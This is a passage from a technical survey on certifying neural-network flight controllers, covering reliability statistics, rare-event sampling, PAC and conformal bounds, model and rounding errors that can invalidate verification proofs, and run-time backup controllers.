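For small networks, modern hardware has weakened this part of the argument. An ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 multiplications per decision, so a graphics processor could plausibly evaluate it a million times a second. At one decision per second of flight, the ten-hour limit corresponds to one failure in 36 trillion decisions, and evaluating that many would take about 14 months. But the test inputs would have to occur in the same proportions as in real flight. Judging whether an advisory was safe also usually requires simulating the rest of the encounter,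 which takes much longer than running the network.

Engineers use reliability growth models to avoid long tests by extrapolating from the failure rates observed as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The model predicted that the program would meet the ten-hour limit after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. The method suits neural networks even less, because retraining changes many weights at once and may introduce new failures while removing old ones.

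Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1%.

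In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Several networks trained on the same data would probably share mistakes too. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that a single program's failures are. Butler and Finelli, who cite the experiment, conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up demonstrating reliability by experiment.

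### Adding evidence from before the tests

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, such as the quality of the design or the record of similar systems. In a simple version, engineers treat this evidence as equivalent to b failure-free hours. After n more hours of testing without a failure, the expected failure rate is 1/(b + n) per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour with 100,000 hours of testing requires b to be 999.9 million, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

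A more useful approach assigns some probability to the controller having no dangerous fault at all. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of this before testing, and assume nothing about the failure rate if they are wrong. After n failure-free hours, the expected failure rate is at most about 0.04/n, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 39 million hours. If they are 99.9% sure, it takes about 370,000 hours, roughly what a hundred busy airliners fly in a year. (These are limits on the expected rate, which is a weaker claim than the 95% bound above.)

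For a neural network, a closed-loop proof could justify some of that initial confidence, to the extent that the model used in the proof matches the aircraft. Good average performance would not justify 99.9% confidence. In 10 million simulated encounters, the ACAS Xu networks performed about as well as the table they approximate, but Bak and Tran still found collisions.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He points out that standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce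 risk.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer simulations

When a simulator is available, plain Monte Carlo draws n sets of conditions x₁ to xₙ as often as they would occur in service and counts the failures. With f(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability is

P ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

With n simulations and a failure probability of P, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nP). Since nP is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% requires about a hundred failures, or 10⁸ simulations if P is 10⁻⁶. Julian and colleagues saw about 1,450 near mid-air collisions in their 10 million encounters, which gives an error of under 3%, but the probability of a near mid-air collision in those encounters was more than a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁶.

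Importance sampling draws the conditions from a different distribution q, called the proposal, which makes failures more common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

P ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability density of x in service. Suppose gust strength follows a bell curve around zero, and a controller fails when a gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million flights. If the proposal is the same curve centred on 4.75, half the simulated flights fail. A failure at exactly 4.75 counts as 1/80,000 of a failure, because gusts of that strength are 80,000 times rarer in service than in the simulations. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 540 simulations instead of 100 million.

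A poorly chosen proposal can cause the estimate to miss a failure mode. Suppose the controller also fails in gusts from the opposite direction beyond 4.5 standard deviations. The true failure probability is then 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, but the proposal centred on +4.75 produces such a gust only about once in 10²⁰ simulations. The estimate therefore settles near 10⁻⁶, and its calculated error is misleadingly small. The estimator is unbiased in theory because these gusts would carry enormous weights if they appeared.

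The cross-entropy method improves the proposal in rounds. Each round simulates a batch of flights and shifts the proposal towards those that came closest to failing. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes this as a way to estimate the probability of near mid-air collisions, but cautions that methods of this kind give no guarantees because they don't necessarily cover every scenario. In the gust example, a first batch with more close calls on one side could shift the proposal away from failures on the other.

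Subset simulation breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_m

For collision avoidance, P₁ might be the probability that two aircraft pass within 5,000 feet, and P₂ the probability that they pass within 3,000 feet given that they pass within 5,000. The program starts with random encounters and keeps the 10% with the smallest miss distances. It then makes small changes to those to produce a new batch, rejecting any that miss by more than the largest distance it kept, and repeats until the aircraft collide. Six levels, each with a probability of one in ten, give a collision probability of 10⁻⁶. About 32,000 simulations would give a 10% error if the encounters at each level were independent. Because later encounters are variations on earlier ones, the number needed is higher, but still far below the 100 million that purely random sampling would need.

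*A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018) cites the use of subset simulation in reliability analysis and of a related particle method to estimate air-traffic collision risk. Both work best when failures lie close to near misses. A network whose command switches abruptly from a left turn to a right turn may fail in a small region surrounded by flights with ample margin. Subset simulation would then probably discard those flights at the first level and underestimate the risk.

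### A runway detector tested 999 times

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often a neural network for camera-based landing fails to detect the runway during an approach. The images came from the X-Plane simulator and varied only in glide slope angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles.

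Moss and colleagues used an operational model to describe how often each combination of angle and distance occurs in service. It centred the angle on 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and made short distances more likely than long ones.

Each test showed only whether the network had detected the runway, so the cross-entropy method had no margin to work with. Moss and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at every point and how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, the program tested three new images:

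- one where the prediction was very uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, favouring conditions common in service.

After 333 rounds, the network had failed on 571 of 999 images, whereas plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures. Moss and colleagues then laid a grid of 250,000 points over the two quantities and calculated the share of operating conditions, weighted by the operational model, for which the Gaussian process predicted failure. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and the estimate had converged after just over 400 images. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 images for a 10% error.

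Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the method's accuracy has to be judged on problems with known answers. On three artificial problems of this kind, its estimates after 999 tests were within 1% of the true values. A further experiment, limited to 90 tests, used a problem with two separate failure regions. Drawing every test from the predicted failure region found the most failures, in 71% of tests, but the estimated probability was still off by 22%. Testing only near predicted boundaries gave an error of 94%, and combining all three ways of choosing tests reduced the error to under 4%.

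The figure of 5.8 × 10⁻³ applies to a single image drawn from the operational model, so it can't be compared directly with a limit per flight hour. A failed detection may not matter if detection succeeds on the next image. But successive images look alike, so failures may come in long runs.

Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the operational model. For example, if a detector failed only on approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees, increasing the model's standard deviation for that angle from 0.5 to 0.75 degrees would raise the estimate about seventeenfold. They recommend learning the operational model from flight data. At the time, they were using the method to supplement the FAA certification process for the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

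### Bounds for examples the network has not seen

Developers often have recorded examples but no reliable simulator. Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds use such examples to limit how often a network errs on new ones. For n test examples that played no part in training, one such bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The guarantee applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the test examples, and it assumes that the developers drew the test examples independently. With 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the network made no errors on those images, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.03%, which is forty times tighter. This PAC bound is looser because its margin has to hold for any observed error rate.

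*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the true error and the error on an independent sample. Error on the training examples is a worse estimate of the true error, because training fits the weights to those examples. A simple PAC bound accounts for this by adding ln N to ln(1/δ), where N is the number of networks that training could have produced.

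An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases, which at 32 bits each gives N = 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰. Even with a million training examples, the margin is 38 percentage points. For a network with a million weights and the same number of examples, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound gives no information. Tighter bounds measure a network's complexity in other ways, but it is still difficult to get useful bounds for large networks.

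Conformal prediction bounds the error of an individual estimate. Suppose developers have 999 runway images that were not used in training, each labelled with the aircraft's true offset from the centreline. They calculate the network's error on every image, sort the errors by size and take the 990th smallest, say 1.2 metres. For a new image, the true offset lies within 1.2 metres of the network's estimate with probability at least 99%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it is at most 1.2 metres if it is among the 990 smallest.

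The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution. The 99% is an average over all conditions, so coverage could be 99.9% by day and much lower at dusk. A useful bound with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would need about a billion calibration images.

Exchangeability is hard to justify when the network steers the aircraft. If a human pilot taxied the aircraft while the developers collected their images, most images will show it near the centreline. A wrong estimate from the network can move the aircraft somewhere the images rarely cover, where the next estimate may be worse. Images from one run also depend on one another, so 10,000 frames taken on a sunny morning may provide little evidence of how the network performs in rain. Even if errors were independent,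 99% coverage per image would leave a 63% chance of at least one error outside the bound in a hundred images.

Treating each complete run as one example solves part of this problem. Developers have the finished controller taxi the aircraft many times under independently chosen conditions and record the largest error in each run. A conformal bound on those errors applies to the whole of a new run under the same range of conditions. Combining this bound with the worst-case analysis that Lin and colleagues applied to TaxiNet could give a probability that the aircraft stays on the runway. However, this method requires hundreds of runs instead of hundreds of images, and developers have to repeat the runs if they change the controller, because the changed controller will take the aircraft to different places.

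### A 2026 proposal for black-box certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying neural networks by statistics alone, without access to their weights. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of input changes, ε, that the network must tolerate. The developer then tests the network with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

1. Choose an image that the network classifies correctly, and make many random changes to it within ε.
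2. For each changed image, record the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them and check again.
4. Use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure.
5. Repeat for many images of one category, average the results, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the square-root term in the PAC bound above.

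The network passes if the average plus the margin is at most the regulator's limit. The regulator must therefore state an acceptable risk before anyone measures the network's actual risk, and another laboratory can repeat the test. The test's assumptions are much harder to defend at a limit of 10⁻⁹, which Levy and Perl adopt from aviation.

The estimate in step 4 depends mostly on the normal curve. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while a thousand samples rarely reach beyond three or four. A statistical test on those samples can't show that the curve is accurate further out. If one change in 10,000 fell in a small region where the network fails badly, a thousand random changes would probably miss it, and the fitted curve could give 10⁻⁹ when the true probability was 10⁻⁴. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a region could lead to certification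 of an unsafe system.

The margin in step 5 is a practical obstacle. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate the required number of samples in advance, but they don't give the number for their own target. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take over 70,000 years at a million images per second. The choice of inequality makes an already difficult demonstration impossible, since counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion samples, provided none failed.

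The procedure starts from correctly classified images, so it measures how often changing an image makes the network misclassify it. It leaves out images that the network already gets wrong, so the result can't be an upper limit on the total failure rate. RoMA also estimates a probability per changed image, while the regulator's limit is per hour. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many images the system processes per hour and how errors on successive images depend on one another.

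The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from an earlier study that compared it with an exact count on ACAS Xu networks. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. If that 1% means percentage points, as it seems to, an error of that size is ten million times the target probability. Levy and Perl's own case study describes how to certify a car's emergency braking system against glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, but reports no measured failure rate. They leave a full trial on a deployed system to future work.

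### What MLEAP found

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find practical ways of meeting its proposed guidance. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project. They examined three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks.

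In *MLEAP Final report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) found that some generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which gives some reason to expect such networks to perform on new data as they did in testing. The bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. Networks that scored better on some complexity measures based on the size of their weights actually generalised worse.

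The bounds also depend on assumptions about data quality, so Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing them with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction. They add that a figure such as 95% accuracy is not enough without information on how the errors are distributed. For a collision avoidance network, errors spread thinly over all encounters might be tolerable, but the same number concentrated in head-on encounters would not be.

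Data representativeness was harder to measure. The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and reviewed over 80 references. None of the methods it tested could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors. Galibert and colleagues describe the methods' results as fuzzy and in need of expert analysis, but useful for organising an assessment.

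They recommend using the operational design domain to specify which data to collect, and the trained network's errors to identify where the data need improvement. Collecting more data to correct those errors can improve the network, but it also changes the mix of examples. A sample with extra fog and night landings, for example, no longer gives a direct estimate of the failure rate in service. Developers then have to reweight the sample, as in importance sampling, or keep a separate test set that reflects normal operation.

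## Differences between the verified model and the flying aircraft

Suppose engineers have proved that a controller never lets two aircraft come within 600 feet of each other, 100 feet more than the limit for a near mid-air collision. Their proof is about a set of equations, and its conclusion may not hold in a real flight. The requirement may leave out situations that occur. The model of the aircraft may be wrong, or the sensor data may arrive late. The onboard computer rounds its results, the program that produced the proof may contain a bug, and the traffic may change after approval.

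### The requirement

In the backward search by Bak and Tran, every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. A drone may first encounter traffic at two miles if it takes off beside a busy airport or if its sensors detect small aircraft late. The analysis also uses the speed ranges on which the networks were trained. The ownship's range starts at 100 feet per second, or about 59 knots, so the analysis does not cover a hovering drone.

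A requirement can also be based on too strong an assumption about the other aircraft. An example is the two VerticalCAS networks that were safe only if the intruder flew level.

Engineers can replay recorded traffic and count the encounters that fall outside the proof's input set. They can then enlarge the set, but this makes the proof harder and may make the property false. For example, in a head-on encounter like those in ACAS Xu property 3, an intruder that the sensor first detects at 1,000 feet may already be too close for any turn to prevent a near miss. The engineers would then have to include a minimum detection range in the operational design domain and show that the sensor achieves it.

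### The aircraft model

Many proofs use aircraft models that omit ordinary features of flight. The quadrotor equations that Sasaki and colleagues give for the 2026 ARCH competition have no wind, drag or motor lag, and the competition's airplane model is even simpler. Only one of the twelve benchmarks, a wheeled vehicle, includes a disturbance in its equations of motion, and it changes the vehicle's acceleration by at most 0.0001.

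The quadrotor equations also appear to contain a sign error. In level flight, a positive yaw rate decreases the heading angle, but the other equations assume it increases the angle. The error doesn't affect the benchmark because the yaw rate starts at zero and nothing in the model changes it. A proof about a vehicle that yaws could use the same wrong sign, and verification tools wouldn't catch it because they don't compare the equations with the real vehicle.

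Errors can also come from the way a program advances the model in time. For discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, the competition uses the forward Euler method, which keeps every rate of change fixed during a step. For an aircraft flying at 800 feet per second and turning at 3 degrees per second, the sideways position error with one-second steps is about 200 feet after ten seconds. Bak and Tran avoid this error by using the exact solution for each second.

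The usual remedy for a doubtful model is to add a disturbance w and prove the property for every w up to some limit. For the one-variable loop from earlier sections, this gives

x′ = 0.5x + w,  with w between −0.1 and 0.1

The state x approaches zero when there is no disturbance w. If w can reach 0.1 in either direction, engineers can prove only that x ends up between −0.2 and 0.2, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds x at 0.2. A larger limit on w covers more real aircraft but gives a weaker guarantee.

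Conformance testing checks whether that limit is large enough:

1. Take a measured state and command from a flight recording.
2. Calculate where the model without disturbance puts the aircraft one control period later.
3. Subtract this prediction from the state the aircraft actually reached.
4. Check that the difference lies within the limit used in the proof.

Suppose the recording shows x = 0.80 and a command of −0.40. The model predicts 0.40, but the aircraft reached 0.47. The difference of 0.07 is within the limit. If the aircraft had reached 0.55, the difference would be 0.15, and the proof would not cover that flight. The engineers would have to repeat the proof, either with an improved model or with the limit raised to 0.15, which would widen the final range to ±0.3.

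Recorded flights can disprove a limit on the difference between the model and the aircraft, but they can't prove that every flight will stay within it. If 300 independent flights all stay within the limit, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of similar flights would exceed it. Summer flights don't test a model of an aircraft with ice on its wings, and a damaged aircraft may need a different model.

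### From simulation to flight

Controllers trained in simulation are especially sensitive to model errors, because training favours whatever works in the simulator. Suppose an error x becomes x′ = x + bu after one step, where u is the command and b measures how strongly the aircraft responds to it. In a simulator with b = 1, the best controller is u = −x, which removes the whole error in one step. But the force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so flying 41% faster doubles b. The same controller then gives x′ = −x, so the error changes sign at every step without shrinking.

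Domain randomisation varies such quantities during training so that the controller must handle many versions of the aircraft. An adversary that alters the aircraft's behaviour, as in the fixed-wing study described earlier, serves a similar purpose. If b can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the controller with the best worst case is u = −0.8x, which leaves at most 60% of the error after each step. However, it performs worse than the original controller on the ordinary aircraft, where b = 1, leaving 20% of the error when the original left none.

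Engineers can again use conformance testing to check whether the chosen range contains the real aircraft. They can send the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the aircraft and compare the resulting paths. A closed-loop comparison alone can hide a model error, because feedback corrects part of it. It can also exaggerate an error, if a small one makes the controller choose a different manoeuvre.

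### Sensing and timing

Returning to the proof of 600 feet, suppose that the intruder closes at 800 feet per second and that the controller acts one second late, a delay the model left out. In that second the separation can shrink by up to 800 feet:

600 − 800 = −200

The proof therefore no longer rules out a collision.

The actual loss depends on the geometry and is often smaller. Suppose the aircraft approach head-on at 400 feet per second each, and the ownship starts turning at 3 degrees per second about 7.6 seconds before they pass. It moves roughly 600 feet sideways by the time they pass. If it starts one second later, it moves only about 450 feet, so the aircraft do not collide but still have a near mid-air collision.

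Adding 800 feet to the required separation would not reliably fix the problem, because a persistent delay affects every advisory and therefore the whole path. With b = 1 and a current measurement, the controller u = −x from the last example removes the error in one step. If its measurement is always one step old, the state cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever.

In the pendulum and VerticalCAS benchmarks, a property that had been proved no longer held after a change in how often the network issues commands or how hard the pilot accelerates.

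The remedy is to include the delay in the model. For ACAS Xu, a delay of exactly one second is easy to include, because the aircraft keeps following the previous advisory for that second and the model already records that advisory. An unknown delay of up to one second is harder to analyze. When the advisory changes from strong left to strong right, the aircraft's heading one second later could be anywhere in a 6-degree range, and the later steps of the analysis must cover all of it. Sensor noise and lost messages also enlarge the set of possible states that the analysis must cover.

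### How rounding invalidates a proof

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, names α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that make this assumption for both the network and their own calculations. Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. The number 16,777,216 is 2²⁴, and the next number this format can hold is 16,777,218. The order of a sum therefore matters:

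(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Each node of a network adds up many products, and software libraries order these additions for speed. *TAO* (2025) lists reordered sums, merged operations and differences in scheduling as reasons the same network can give different results on different systems.

Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives an example in which the 32-bit version does decrease. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. At the second input, the denominator is just above 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and rounding increases the denominator enough to lower the result.

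Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to defeat proofs about image classifiers. They worked with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, as follows:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that small changes leave its classification the same.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the classification.
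3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding tips the network into the wrong class.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same networks and disproved the verified claim in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation using the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutional layers quickly but with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the most resistant implementation failed in eight.

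MIPVerify's analysis is exact apart from rounding, so it leaves no slack. Murray asked whether a looser method would absorb the errors. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin between the network's best score and a competing score can change as the input changes. If the input can move by a distance ε, the network keeps its answer when

margin > Lε

Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been mathematically proved correct. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only when ε was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found none at the values of ε used in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3.

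He then altered a classifier of handwritten digits by adding 1,000,000 to every node of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they increase the rounding errors about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and Murray's search proved 24 of those certificates false. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

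Aircraft developers have no reason to sabotage their networks, so the result for ordinary networks is more relevant to them. It suggests that rounding seldom matters unless two scores nearly tie. However, an advisory network's scores nearly tie wherever its advice changes, and a change from left to right can send the aircraft along a different path. A closed-loop proof should therefore allow both advisories when their scores differ by less than the largest possible rounding error.

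### Allowing for rounding, and what it costs

Murray's own certifier requires the margin to exceed Lε plus a limit D on the effect of rounding anywhere within ε of the input. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. For the last column, Murray reduced D by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring the difference.

| Network's task | Real arithmetic | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
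|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle-physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

Accounting for rounding error did not reduce the number of inputs the certifier approved for 64-bit networks, but for 16-bit networks the certifier approved none. The results differ because the error limit for a sum grows with the number of terms multiplied by the format's relative rounding error. For the 3,072 inputs of a colour photograph in 16-bit arithmetic, this product is 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the quantities in the sum. For a 50-node ACAS Xu layer in 32-bit arithmetic, it is only 0.000003. Rounding should therefore have little effect on a flight controller of that size, although these experiments covered only classifiers.

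Such a limit holds only for implementations that follow the assumed rules. Jia and Rinard recommend that a verifier's developers state those rules explicitly, because a faster algorithm or a different chip can invalidate the result. A developer can also use libraries that always add in the same order, but *TAO* reports that eliminating the variation considerably reduces performance and increases engineering work.

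A more direct approach is to verify the program that will fly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The verifiers improved considerably after the researchers released an earlier version of the benchmark, but they are not yet ready to verify the code of even an ACAS Xu network.

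### Networks that use whole numbers

Many small processors run networks on 8-bit integers, which avoids most of these problems. Integer sums are exact in any order if the hardware has enough bits to hold them. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes a controller that rounds its inputs to integers and then uses only integers. Each layer multiplies and adds integers, sets negative results to zero, and rescales the rest to fit the next layer's range.

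The integer network is a different function from the original, however, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it. If 8 bits have to represent distances up to 60,760 feet, neighbouring values are about 240 feet apart. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) warns that rounding the inputs can significantly change a controller's behaviour. It tested part of ACAS Xu property 10 on a binarised network, an extreme form of quantisation, with 8-bit inputs. A solver proved the property in 5.7 seconds, against 41.4 seconds for an ordinary network, but the binarised network's training error was 36% higher. (The paper's table lists the property as true for the ordinary network, while its text implies the opposite.)

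Verifying the integer network itself is possible at the scale of ACAS Xu. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) checked quantised versions of all 45 networks against ten properties and obtained 55 proofs for particular networks. The study starts from these proofs to analyse single-bit changes to the stored weights. Such changes matter for aircraft even without an attacker, because cosmic radiation can also flip bits in memory. Flipping the leading bit of a signed 8-bit weight changes it by half its range.

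Quantisation doesn't make verification easy in theory. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) notes that fixed-point numbers are added digit by digit, whereas floating-point numbers must first be aligned. It proves that verification is in PSPACE, a class at least as large as NP, for floating-point formats with fixed-length exponents. The general floating-point case remains open.

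If a network has few inputs, engineers can verify it without a solver. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) places a rounding step in front of an ACAS Xu network and then runs the network on every possible rounded input. If the test uses the same software and hardware as the aircraft, its results include all the effects of rounding. But the number of runs grows quickly with the number of input bits. Five inputs of 8 bits each allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take 13 days to test at a million per second. With 10 bits each, the test would take 36 years.

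### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers also round numbers, which can make them report a network as robust when it isn't. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one node computes a huge number plus 1 minus the same huge number. When they ran the network, it added the 1 last and got the right answer, 1. The solvers behind MIPVerify used a different order and got 0, so MIPVerify missed all the inputs that violate the property. The researchers tested 8,500 versions of this network with three solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly reported every version as robust. Because the huge weights would be easy to notice, they also tried spreading them over 20 or 50 layers, and the attack still nearly always worked. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues suspect that others exist.

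Verification tools also make mistakes without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite studies in which Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks. Such mistakes are hard to detect because the right answers to most benchmark questions are unknown. If a tool wrongly claims a proof, the organisers of a competition find out only if someone produces a counterexample. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this with questions that have hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof is wrong. Passing such a test gives some confidence in a tool but doesn't show that its next proof is correct.

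A proof certificate lets engineers check each result separately. A counterexample is its own certificate, but when a verifier proves a property, it has to record the argument. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and the claim y ≤ 1.5, the record would divide the problem at x = 0. For the right half, it would list three facts:

y ≥ 1.5 (the supposed violation),  y = x,  x ≤ 1

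Together they give 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The left half works the same way with −x in place of x. A checking program only has to confirm that the two halves cover every input and that the listed facts lead to a contradiction. It can use exact fractions, and it can be far shorter than the verifier because it doesn't search for the proof.

Proof certificates require extra storage and time. A proof that needed a million splits has about a million records, which the verifier must save as it works. The check also depends on someone having stated the property and copied the network correctly, and a certificate that assumes real arithmetic doesn't cover rounding on the aircraft.

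The alternative is to prove the verifier correct once. Murray describes an earlier certifier of this kind that needed tens of hours to calculate exact limits for the colour-photograph network. His version does the same calculation in 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics behind it, apart from some standard facts that Murray assumed, but the program itself, about 2,000 lines of Python, has no proof. Murray used AI tools throughout the work, including for the formal proofs. The proof assistant checks those proofs whoever wrote them, but a person still has to read the assumptions and confirm that the theorems mean what they should.

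### Changes in operation

A model that was accurate when approved can become inaccurate later. A new airport can change which encounters are common, repainted runway markings can produce images that the training data lacked, and an operator can begin flying in colder weather. Some of these changes take the aircraft outside its operational design domain. A monitor can immediately detect an outside temperature below the approved minimum, because one measurement is enough.

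Other changes keep every measurement within its approved range but alter how often certain conditions occur. A proof that covers the whole range still holds after such a change, but an estimated failure probability may not. Suppose the approved estimate assumed that an intruder descends steeply through the ownship's altitude in one encounter in 1,000, and new traffic makes this four times as common. After 2,000 encounters, engineers would see about eight such cases instead of the expected two. If the rate had not changed, only about one in 900 samples of this size would contain eight or more. The change would therefore be clear, but only after the aircraft had flown through those encounters.

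Combinations of conditions are harder to monitor than single conditions. The training data may include many examples of low sun and many of wet runways, but none of low sun reflected in a wet runway. Ten conditions with five levels each produce nearly 10 million combinations, so most will be absent from any dataset. Engineers have to decide which combinations matter, and they may learn about some only from incidents in service.

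When monitoring shows that the traffic or the weather has changed, the operator can restrict flights to the original conditions or ask the developer to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat the proofs, quantise the network again and verify the quantised version. The old flight recordings are still useful for checking the aircraft model in the states they cover.

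## Backup controllers and flight tests

Unlike the methods so far, which are applied before flight, run-time assurance checks each of the network's commands during the flight. A monitor program predicts where the command would take the aircraft. If a simpler backup controller could no longer recover the aircraft from there, a switch gives control to the backup. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the sensors, so nobody has to analyse the network. The network can therefore be of any size, and retraining it doesn't invalidate the argument.

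### The switching rule

Let R, the recoverable region, be the set of all states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. In each control period, the monitor takes the current state x and the network's command u and calculates the next state g(x, u). The rule is

use the network's command if g(x, u) lies in R; otherwise use the backup's command

An aircraft that starts in R then never leaves it, because either the network's command leads to another state in R or the backup takes over in a state from which it can keep the aircraft safe. VerSAILLE's control envelopes use the same reasoning, but a solver checks the network in every state before the flight, whereas a monitor checks only the aircraft's current state.

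Suppose the backup only has to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, and does so by pulling up at 16 feet per second squared, half the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft descending at v feet per second loses v²/32 feet before it levels off, so it is recoverable if it is higher than that. The network makes one decision per second, and the aircraft is at 450 feet, descending at 100 feet per second.

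| Network's command | Height after 1 s | Descent rate after 1 s | Height the backup needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the descent | 350 ft | 100 ft/s | 313 ft | Allow |
| Steepen the descent | 345 ft | 110 ft/s | 378 ft | Switch to backup |

If the network holds the descent and then commands it to continue, the next height would be 250 feet, so the backup takes over at 350 feet and levels off about 37 feet above the ground. If the aircraft takes half a second to respond to the pull-up, it loses another 50 feet and hits the ground, so the monitor should already have rejected the first command. The aircraft also hits the ground if the altimeter reads 50 feet too high, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly.

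### Computing the recoverable region

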